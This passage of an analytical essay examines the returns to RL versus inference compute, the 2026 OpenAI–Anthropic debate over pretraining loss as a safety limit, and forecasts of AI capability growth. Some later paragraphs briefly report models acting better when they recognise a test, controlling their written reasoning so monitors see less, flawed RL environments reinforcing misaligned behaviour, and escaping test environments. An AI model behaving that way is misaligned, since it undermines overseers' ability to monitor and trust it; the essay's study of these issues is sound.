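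Ord does not conclude from this that developers will give up RL. He suggests that a sensible budget would divide compute in proportion to what each doubling achieves, perhaps 3:1:2 between pretraining, RL and inference. Those proportions match his exchange rates, in which two tenfold increases in pretraining equal six in RL or three in inference compute. RL would get a quarter of the training budget. In the chess experiments, where researchers could measure the best split directly, RL's share was 20% to 28% for the larger models. The agreement may be a coincidence, but an inefficient method can still deserve a substantial share of compute.

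### Longer answers and better answers

RL makes a model's answers of a given length more accurate, and it also teaches the model to make good use of much longer answers. The training is a one-time cost, but the longer answers add a cost every time the model is used. Ord tries to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*.

He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its starting point. When he plots accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7's results fall on a straight line, and Sonnet 3.5 sits slightly below it. The vertical gap between Sonnet 3.5 and the line is the gain from RL at a fixed answer length, and the further rise along the line, as answers become up to 30 times longer, is the gain from inference compute.

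| Test | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The data come from Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who had suggested a roughly even split. They measured the contribution of RL by switching off Sonnet 3.7's hidden reasoning, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's, so they credited RL with some of the benefit of longer answers. Ord's method corrects for this. Ho and Berg warn in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that their estimates are highly uncertain and that the benefit of reasoning varies a lot between tests. Ord admits that a straight line fits poorly near 0%, where the older model scores on the AIME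 test, but says that curved fits also leave the RL gain much smaller.

If Sonnet 3.7 started from something better than the older model, the true RL gain would be even smaller. However, the older model was a finished commercial product, not strictly a base model. The comparison leaves out whatever post-training it had already received, so it can divide only the effect of the extra training that made Sonnet 3.7 a reasoning model, not the whole effect of RL.

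The percentages also depend on whether RL or longer answers are counted first. Suppose that the older model, given 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems, would gain only 4 points because it can't use them productively. Counting the tokens first would then credit longer answers with 4 of the 34 points and RL with the other 30, whereas Ord credits longer answers with 28. Both calculations are valid because most of the gain requires both RL and longer answers, and Ord says that RL is what makes the long answers productive. His figures show who pays for the improvement and when, but they are not evidence that RL contributed little.

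Answer length also affects how to interpret pass@k results, which count attempts regardless of length. In the earlier example, one attempt by a trained model with p = 0.5 was worth about 346 attempts by a base model with p = 0.002. If the trained model's answers are 30 times as long, each one takes as much computation as 30 of the base model's, and the saving in computation shrinks from 346-fold to about 12-fold. The 12-fold figure would matter to an attacker who can check attempts automatically.

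### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's response, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agrees with Ord that RL's gains come largely from longer outputs, and that when a model can already solve a task with more inference compute, buying that compute is often cheaper than buying more RL. It suggests that Ord underrates inference, because he mostly ignores methods such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. It disagrees with him about how long the inference costs last and how poor the returns to RL are.

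The reply on costs is that any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Costs fall because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, software and chips improve, and developers train models to reason more briefly.

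At those rates, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer disappears in about one and a half to two years, so longer answers need not stay expensive. Ord's point about the frontier still holds, because anyone who wants the newest abilities as soon as they exist pays the high price. If each new generation needs far longer answers than the last, the price at the frontier can keep rising while older abilities get cheaper. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may also look faster than it is, because small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

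Epoch AI's reply is more damaging to the 10,000-fold estimate. Epoch objects that Ord estimates his slopes from a handful of points, on charts that lack details an outsider would need. It also says the axes have no numbers, which is true of the original o1 graphs but not of the later version Ord found. More importantly, the slope can change with the training method. In the Meta-led scaling experiments, performance on comparable tests rose more than twice as steeply with the improved recipe as with GRPO. Those runs were much smaller than o1's, so they can't replace Ord's figure, but they indicate that it could change considerably with the recipe. If a better recipe doubled the RL slope and left the inference slope unchanged, the two slopes would be equal, and matching 100 times more inference compute would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000.

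OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when it trained o1 and o3, since RL was such a small part of the cost. Epoch AI thinks that better algorithms, and especially better and more varied training tasks, have probably improved the returns from RL since then. This is plausible, but Epoch AI gives no measurement from a frontier model.

The FrontierMath figures can't confirm or refute Ord's rule. GPT-5.2 needed about one-ninth as many tokens as o4-mini, and under the rule a saving of that size requires about 74 times more RL. A smaller increase could have been enough if RL had become more efficient or if other differences between the models helped. Other differences almost certainly did help, because o4-mini is a small model and the two differ in much more than RL. Most comparisons between released products have the same limitation.

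### Tasks that more inference compute doesn't reach

Ord's formula treats RL and inference compute as interchangeable at a fixed rate. Epoch AI argues that RL also enables tasks that a model couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, and gives many of METR's tasks as examples. Critics in online discussions made the same point with Grok 4. They doubted that a version with 10,000 times less RL would match the finished model if it ran for 100 times as long, as Ord's formula implies it should. Accuracy stops rising once a model runs long enough, and RL may raise the maximum accuracy it can reach.

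Ord replied that he had never denied this. He argues that RL makes longer reasoning useful, and that users then have to pay for that reasoning to get the benefit. Epoch AI agrees, since harder tasks often take more steps and RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into each token. They still differ, mostly in emphasis and in how many of these new tasks they expect each further tenfold increase in RL to enable models to do.

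That question is close to the one about sharpening and expansion, with tokens in place of attempts. If a model could already solve a task given enough tokens, more RL lets it solve the task with fewer tokens or more reliably. But if RL lets the model solve a task that no realistic number of tokens was enough for before, the formula fails, as the sharpening view does. We can't tell from OpenAI's graphs how often this happens, because they come from a contest on which the model already scored 20% or more at the low end.

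Unlike most published comparisons, each pair of graphs uses the same model and the same test, so a peculiarity of AIME that affects the slope of one line should affect the other similarly. This makes the ratio of the slopes more trustworthy than either slope alone. However, the RL evidence comes from one company, one kind of mathematics problem and two early models, and a score of 88% left little room to measure the effect of further training. The evidence supports the view that RL was a less efficient use of computation than longer answers for models of that period, but it is too limited to give forecasters an exact rate for today's models.

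If Ord's rule is even roughly right, evaluators can use it to estimate the effect of later training without running that training. Giving a model ten times as many tokens during a test would approximate what 100 times more RL would achieve at the normal length, which is far more training than an evaluator could afford. If performance on a dangerous task is still climbing at ten times the usual length, the evaluator should expect later training to bring that performance into ordinary use. If performance has plateaued at a low level, the result is less reassuring than it looks, because the test would miss any abilities that RL adds beyond the reach of inference compute.

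Falling costs are another reason to test with budgets that seem extravagant. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy a complex web interface for $50,000. At the fastest rate of decline, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. An evaluator who dismissed a successful cyberattack because the computation cost $50,000 would be relying on a high price that might last only a year or two.

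## Pretraining loss and capability in frontier models

Ord had to work from launch charts because developers published little about how they trained their models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a more useful record of how well their base models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5 and the first Claude. Outsiders can now compare the quality of a base model with the ability of the product built on it. The companies draw different conclusions from the comparison, and they are arguing about it because each wants a measure that could help slow AI development.

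### What the loss measures

To measure pretraining loss, developers set aside some text that the model never trains on. They run the base model over it and note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p

where n is the number of tokens. A token to which the model gave an even chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. The same quantity goes by the names cross-entropy and log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e^loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

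A model with a loss of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.7, and one with a loss of 0.76 has a perplexity of 2.1. But over a file of 1,000 tokens, the second model assigns the actual text a probability about 10^100 times higher. Better prediction also allows the file to be compressed further, since a token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode. The file would take about 1,430 bits with the first model and about 1,100 with the second.

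The loss is an average over tokens, though, so a large improvement in a rare skill may barely change it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some specialised skill, and a model learns to raise the probability it gives those tokens from 0.01 to 0.5. This lowers the loss by only 0.0004. Two base models with the same loss to three decimal places could therefore differ in several such skills.

### Pachocki's case for tracking loss

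In a post for OpenAI on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki argued for a simplified picture in which pretraining creates a model's abilities, including ones nobody predicted, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL then draw out the ones a developer wants. If that is right, the best single measure of progress is the quality of the base model. OpenAI measures this quality on its internal codebase, which outsiders have never seen and which the models have therefore presumably not memorised. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, includes their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

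Pachocki links particular levels of loss to particular abilities:

| Loss | Model | What he says appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Later models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | A model he does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |

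He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He worries most about research on pretraining itself. His colleagues had been giving models open mathematics problems for over a year before one model began to solve them in quick succession. If the same thing happened in deep learning research, perhaps as early as 2027, AI could find ways to improve pretraining faster than anyone could improve monitoring of the resulting models.

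He therefore proposes common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He has not proposed a figure for the first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

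Loss is useful for this purpose because developers can measure it before RL begins and because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. GPT-4 had nearly perfect scores on many of the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so those tests could not have measured improvements in later models.

Loss also seems to be a better guide to capability than the amount of computation used in training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a figure that several laws use as a threshold. These included some that were the most capable models of their time. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the exchange by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs.

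Pachocki concedes four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. And nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

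Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much a given fall in loss matters. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed 21% of the avoidable error, and going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of what was left. If it were 0.30, the figures would be 12% and 15%. The step that Pachocki is most worried about could remove a much larger share of the avoidable error than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did, or only a slightly larger share.

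### Kaplan's pairs of models

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He then published the losses of Anthropic's models and compared them with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains. Each model gets an ability number and each benchmark a difficulty number on the same scale. In the usual form of the theory, the expected score on a benchmark is

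1 / (1 + e^(−a (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer fits all the numbers at once, so it can rate a model that has taken only some of the tests. The scale has no natural zero, and a gain of ten points does not have to mean the same thing at 130 as at 170.

机器之心 took these values from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
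|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
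| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased Claude, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its base models are better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in a public one, which may make Claude look better by comparison.

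Epoch AI's results broadly support the scores for two OpenAI models. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, each with a margin of one or two points. Anthropic's score of 149 for o3 is about two points higher, but that difference doesn't affect the argument.

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so this rise equals about a year and a half of progress. The three Sonnets show the same pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, so a rule based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through.

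### How far the pairs support Kaplan

These figures show that pretraining loss alone is not enough to measure a finished model's ability. Pachocki had already conceded this, but the size of the effect is new. The pairs are much weaker evidence about how the improvement came about, including whether RL sharpened existing abilities or added new ones.

The comparisons usefully hold the base model nearly constant. GPT-4o and o1 may share a base model, which would explain why their losses agree to three decimal places. The three Sonnets may share one too, which fits Ord's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet. But matching losses don't prove that models share a base, since models with the same average loss can differ in particular skills.

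Much else changed between the models. o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use far more inference compute than GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could also reason this way, gained 7.6 points over its predecessor, compared with 2.9 points for the previous step. Ord attributes most of its improvement on three tests to longer answers, although RL made those longer answers useful. The developers may also have added new fine-tuning examples, better tools or text written by other models. They publish too little about these stages for anyone to separate the contributions.

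The index can't settle the question either, because it is built from ordinary benchmark scores, which measure each model as people normally use it. A rise from 127 to 149 is equally consistent with sharpening and with expansion. To test for sharpening, somebody would have to find out whether GPT-4o could already solve the problems o3 solves in a thousand attempts.

If RL only draws out what pretraining created, as Pachocki's picture has it, then a base model about as good as GPT-4's already contained most of what o3 could do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi, a blogger who writes about AI, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. On the elicitation view, almost every capability OpenAI added in those years was already latent in 2023, and no evaluator found it. That view is therefore reassuring only if evaluators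 can elicit capabilities as well as developers will be able to a few years later.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is also weaker evidence against Pachocki than it looks, because GPT-4.5 had not gone through o3's long reasoning training. In the chess experiments, a model with a lower pretraining loss gained more from the same amount of RL. If language models behave similarly, GPT-4.5 with o3's training might well have beaten o3, and a rule that stopped GPT-4.5 first would have stopped the model with more potential. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the limit is supposed to track what a model can do today or what it could do if someone developed it further. An evaluator worried about stolen weights has reason to care about the second.

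GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 provide a little evidence that pretraining matters. Neither is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. A straight line through the two models, extended to GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, predicts a score of 178, close to the actual 176.4. The same line misses o3 by 21 points. The close match for GPT-6.2 Astra must be partly luck, because that model has had a great deal of RL and the line allows for none. These results show how easily a few pairs can support either company's view, depending on which ones we choose.

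### The fall in loss during 2026

The strongest evidence for Pachocki's view comes from 2026, when OpenAI's losses started to fall quickly and its models began to do things that had seemed far off. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analysed his data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

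The earlier trend was uneven, however. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only about 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, two years later. A straight line through that period hides this slowdown. Part of the acceleration in 2026 may be a return to roughly the pace seen before GPT-4.

The timing is consistent with pretraining driving capability, but doesn't prove that it does. thezvi objects that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so the lower loss and the new mathematical results may coincide without one causing the other. OpenAI was also doing more RL, so later training confounds Pachocki's comparison between a base model at 0.76 and earlier ones, just as longer answers confound Kaplan's comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

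No one forecast which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the chart came out, and Pachocki says much the same. The levels in his table describe the past. They support a general expectation that new abilities will appear at lower losses, but they don't help a forecaster predict what those abilities will be or whether they will be dangerous.

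According to 机器之心, METR found that the capability index did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in loss did. If capability depended mainly on loss, with RL playing a constant supporting role, the index should have clearly accelerated too when the fall in loss became seven times faster. One possible explanation is that benchmarks miss the abilities that impressed Pachocki, such as solving problems whose answers nobody knew. Another is that the index stretches or compresses progress at different levels, since its units have no fixed meaning.

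METR has suggested another explanation, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and the loss doesn't measure this. If OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came largely from learning to use long answers, and its gains in 2026 came more from better base models, overall capability could have grown at a fairly even rate while the loss first stayed flat and then dropped. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

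The chess experiments suggest a similar account, in which OpenAI first did more RL on base models of roughly constant quality, then got more from that RL by starting from better base models. This seems to me the most natural reading of both companies' data, but testing it would require knowing how much RL each model received, and the published pairs don't include that.

Anthropic's more recent models also fit a mixed account. Between Fable 5 and the unreleased model of November 2026, the loss fell by a tenth and the index rose by 16 points. But Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was less than 1% lower. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly lower. It also scored 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2, which had almost the same loss, perhaps because the August model had less later training.

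If OpenAI's faster pace continues, its base models will soon reach the level that worries Pachocki. 机器之心 gives the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model as 0.732. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old pace of 0.022 a year, the same steps would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years, which would leave much more time to agree on a limit. The faster estimate rests on a few models released within one year.

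### Doubts about the measurements

thezvi notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse.

For example, suppose that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4o's cuts it into 950. At the published losses of 0.91 and 0.904 per token, their total losses on the file are 910 and 859. The true improvement is then 5.6%, although the published loss per token falls by less than 1%. A difference in tokenizers could therefore explain some of the apparent pause in pretraining after GPT-4. It would not affect the comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if all three use the same tokenizer.

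Reporting bits per byte could make losses comparable across tokenizers, because it divides the total loss by the length of the original file instead of the number of tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested this when he published the loss of Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. That model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the text. Suleyman called this access a special case, and other developers would need a different test.

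According to the Microsoft figure, MAI-2 Base and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol have about the same loss, but different companies then train them in different ways. Similar index scores for the finished products would support Pachocki's view that the base model largely determines capability, while a large gap would support Kaplan's.

A loss measured in bits per byte would still depend on which text is used. OpenAI's test consists of code, and a developer that trained on more code would get a lower loss without necessarily improving at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges that the loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models were trained on. In 2026, the loss may have overstated general ability if OpenAI put more code into pretraining to improve its programming products.

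OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement method. thezvi doubts this. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.90 to 0.76, since every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them. A change in the training data is a more plausible source of distortion because it could produce a large and consistent fall.

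Anthropic's curve is a partial check because it comes from a different company using different text. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, a fall of about 0.02 a year. From then to the unreleased model of November 2026, going by the figures above, the loss fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. Pretraining does seem to have sped up at both companies, but the sevenfold figure may partly reflect OpenAI's particular circumstances or its test.

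### What a limit on loss would encourage

Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss for two reasons besides its failure to reflect RL. One is that developers could easily raise the reported loss. They usually shrink each update at the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could postpone that step and report a higher loss for a model that would end up just as good. It could also train the model partly on another objective, or present the test text in a format the model isn't used to.

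A developer could do all of this without lying and at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't choose a model for its low pretraining loss. Making a finished model look weak on a broad capability index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie to auditors about a strong one. This seems right for ordinary commercial models, but an unreleased model has no customers, and a developer could leave some of its abilities undeveloped until after the test.

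The other objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards RL. A company at the limit could take a smaller, cheaper base model and use much more RL to train it. It could even move ordinary next-token prediction into a stage it labelled RL. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raises a related worry about laws that assume AI becomes more capable through larger pretraining runs.

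How well a limit on pretraining loss would work depends partly on whether RL can add new abilities or only sharpens existing ones, which is disputed. If RL can add abilities, the limit would not cap capability. If RL only sharpens, the limit would cap capability, but regulators would not know at what level.

A limit of 0.90 would have excluded GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which differ by up to 22 points on the index. A safety limit needs an upper bound on capabilities. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

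Kaplan also thinks that heavy RL is the more dangerous way to make a model capable. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model. If one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training will reinforce it. 机器之心 reports that flawed environments contributed to some of Anthropic's recent incidents. In automated audits of four models that went through later training at about the same time, misaligned behaviour was less common in those with larger base models. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

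Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The audits compare larger and smaller base models, so they also don't directly address the main worry, which is about giving the same base model much more RL.

Better pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because as loss falls they can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he proposes improving the monitoring models at the same rate so they can catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment. Pachocki doubts that monitoring will keep up, and neither has published evidence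 that would settle the question.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working at each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" alongside loss, so the two proposals are closer than they sound in the exchange.

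A developer can measure loss before RL starts, but it can take the additional measurements only on a finished model, which someone could already be using or stealing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. The wait would apply whether the model's abilities came from pretraining or RL, so a developer could not avoid it by moving computation from one to the other.

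## Capability forecasts and how they have fared

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how to measure an existing model. A forecaster also has to assume how much RL will add each year, and plausible assumptions lead to very different forecasts after a few years.

### Three scenarios from one starting point

Suppose that the best model scores 160 on a capability index, and that the index has been rising by 14 points a year, 6 from better base models and 8 from RL. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative, though the scale resembles that of the Epoch Capabilities Index.)

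If RL is a one-off gain, it might add 8 more points in the coming year and nothing after that. If it is a steady multiplier on each new base model, every point that pretraining adds becomes 2⅓ points in the finished model, and RL adds nothing further until a better base model arrives. If RL is an independent source of growth, it adds 8 points a year regardless of the base model.

| Role of RL | After one year | After three years | Three years, if base models stop improving | Three years, if base models improve twice as fast |
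|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 174 | 186 | 168 | 204 |
| Multiplier | 174 | 202 | 160 | 244 |
| Independent source | 174 | 202 | 184 | 220 |

One year of data can't distinguish between any of these. Even three years of steady progress can't distinguish a multiplier from an independent source, because their forecasts differ only when pretraining speeds up or slows down.

Even if RL only sharpens, the pessimistic top row doesn't follow. As long as pretraining keeps producing base models that can occasionally do things the last one couldn't, RL can multiply those gains and progress continues. The bottom row is harder to reconcile with pure sharpening, since RL would have to keep finding unused ability in the same base model year after year. If the cost claim is right, either of the lower rows could turn into the top one when developers can no longer afford the next tenfold increase in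 RL.

No single row fits all the earlier evidence. In the chess experiments, RL added more to models with better pretraining, as it would if it multiplied the effect of pretraining. But Epoch AI's index rose by about 18 points from GPT-4o to o3 while pretraining loss barely changed, which looks more like a one-off gain or growth independent of pretraining.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI has looked for a change of pace in its index several times. In one analysis, it took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and chose the date that gave the smallest total squared error.

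The best-fitting date for the bend in the trend was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, a speed-up of 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%. When the analysts repeated the fit on resampled data, the 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes was 1.3 to 3.1. The bent line beat a straight line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra parameters. Progress probably sped up, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain.

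The estimated date of the bend is hard to reconcile with RL as the cause, because the 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024 and OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September. The likely reason for the early date is that the method required its two lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It found that record-setting reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other on the day the first reasoning models came out. Extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in about February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster growth could therefore look like a bend several months earlier.

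The 8-point difference between the two rates is not a reliable measure of RL's contribution. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slower trend line, for non-reasoning models, ends in February 2025, and nobody knows how fast those models would have improved after that. Reasoning models also use more computation per answer, which may explain part of the difference.

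Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability by fitting each curve to early data and scoring its predictions of later data. Three measures showed a speed-up: the index, a combined mathematics score, and METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time). These three were best described by a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by growth two to three times as fast as before. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

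The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at that kind of work. If so, the benefits of RL may not carry over even from one kind of programming task to another. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up would be easy to miss.

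### A single doubling or a continuing acceleration

An industry-wide trend can hide differences between companies. In November 2026, nostalgebraist, a writer on the forum LessWrong, analysed OpenAI and Anthropic separately and found that each had doubled its pace of progress once, at different dates. The writer attributes each doubling to the arrival of large-scale RL at that company. If that is right, forecasters should expect the faster pace to continue but have no reason to expect another doubling.

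The different dates are some evidence for this interpretation, because a shared cause such as a new generation of chips would probably have helped both companies at about the same time. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, and METR measures the company's faster pace from October 2025. If RL caused that speed-up, the important change must have been a later increase in the scale of RL, not its first use.

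Epoch AI's public scores give only a rough check. Anthropic's released models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 22 a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If we end with Claude Opus 5, released six weeks later, the second figure drops to 18. OpenAI's models gained about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5. They gained about 16 or 17 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or 21 a year if we start from GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5. OpenAI's progress may therefore have sped up a second time, which would not fit a single doubling, or it may not have sped up at all since 2024.

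The main rival explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, proposed using such an index to detect this speedup. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for it, with access to staff, training data and the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

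The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a measured speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 times and its rough estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled and that estimate is right, the pace would have risen by about 20% without AI assistance.

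Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR and Anthropic researchers also disagree or are unsure about how to read much of the evidence. METR itself treats the investigation's most dramatic number, a twelvefold productivity gain that employees reported in informal polls, as very weak evidence. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

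Critics have suggested that increased spending explains the speed-up better. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, notes the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, and the spending figures don't directly contradict that. Steady growth in computation, however rapid, would explain steady progress but not an acceleration. But a company can also spend on experiments and on running its own models, and the public evidence doesn't show how much that spending helped.

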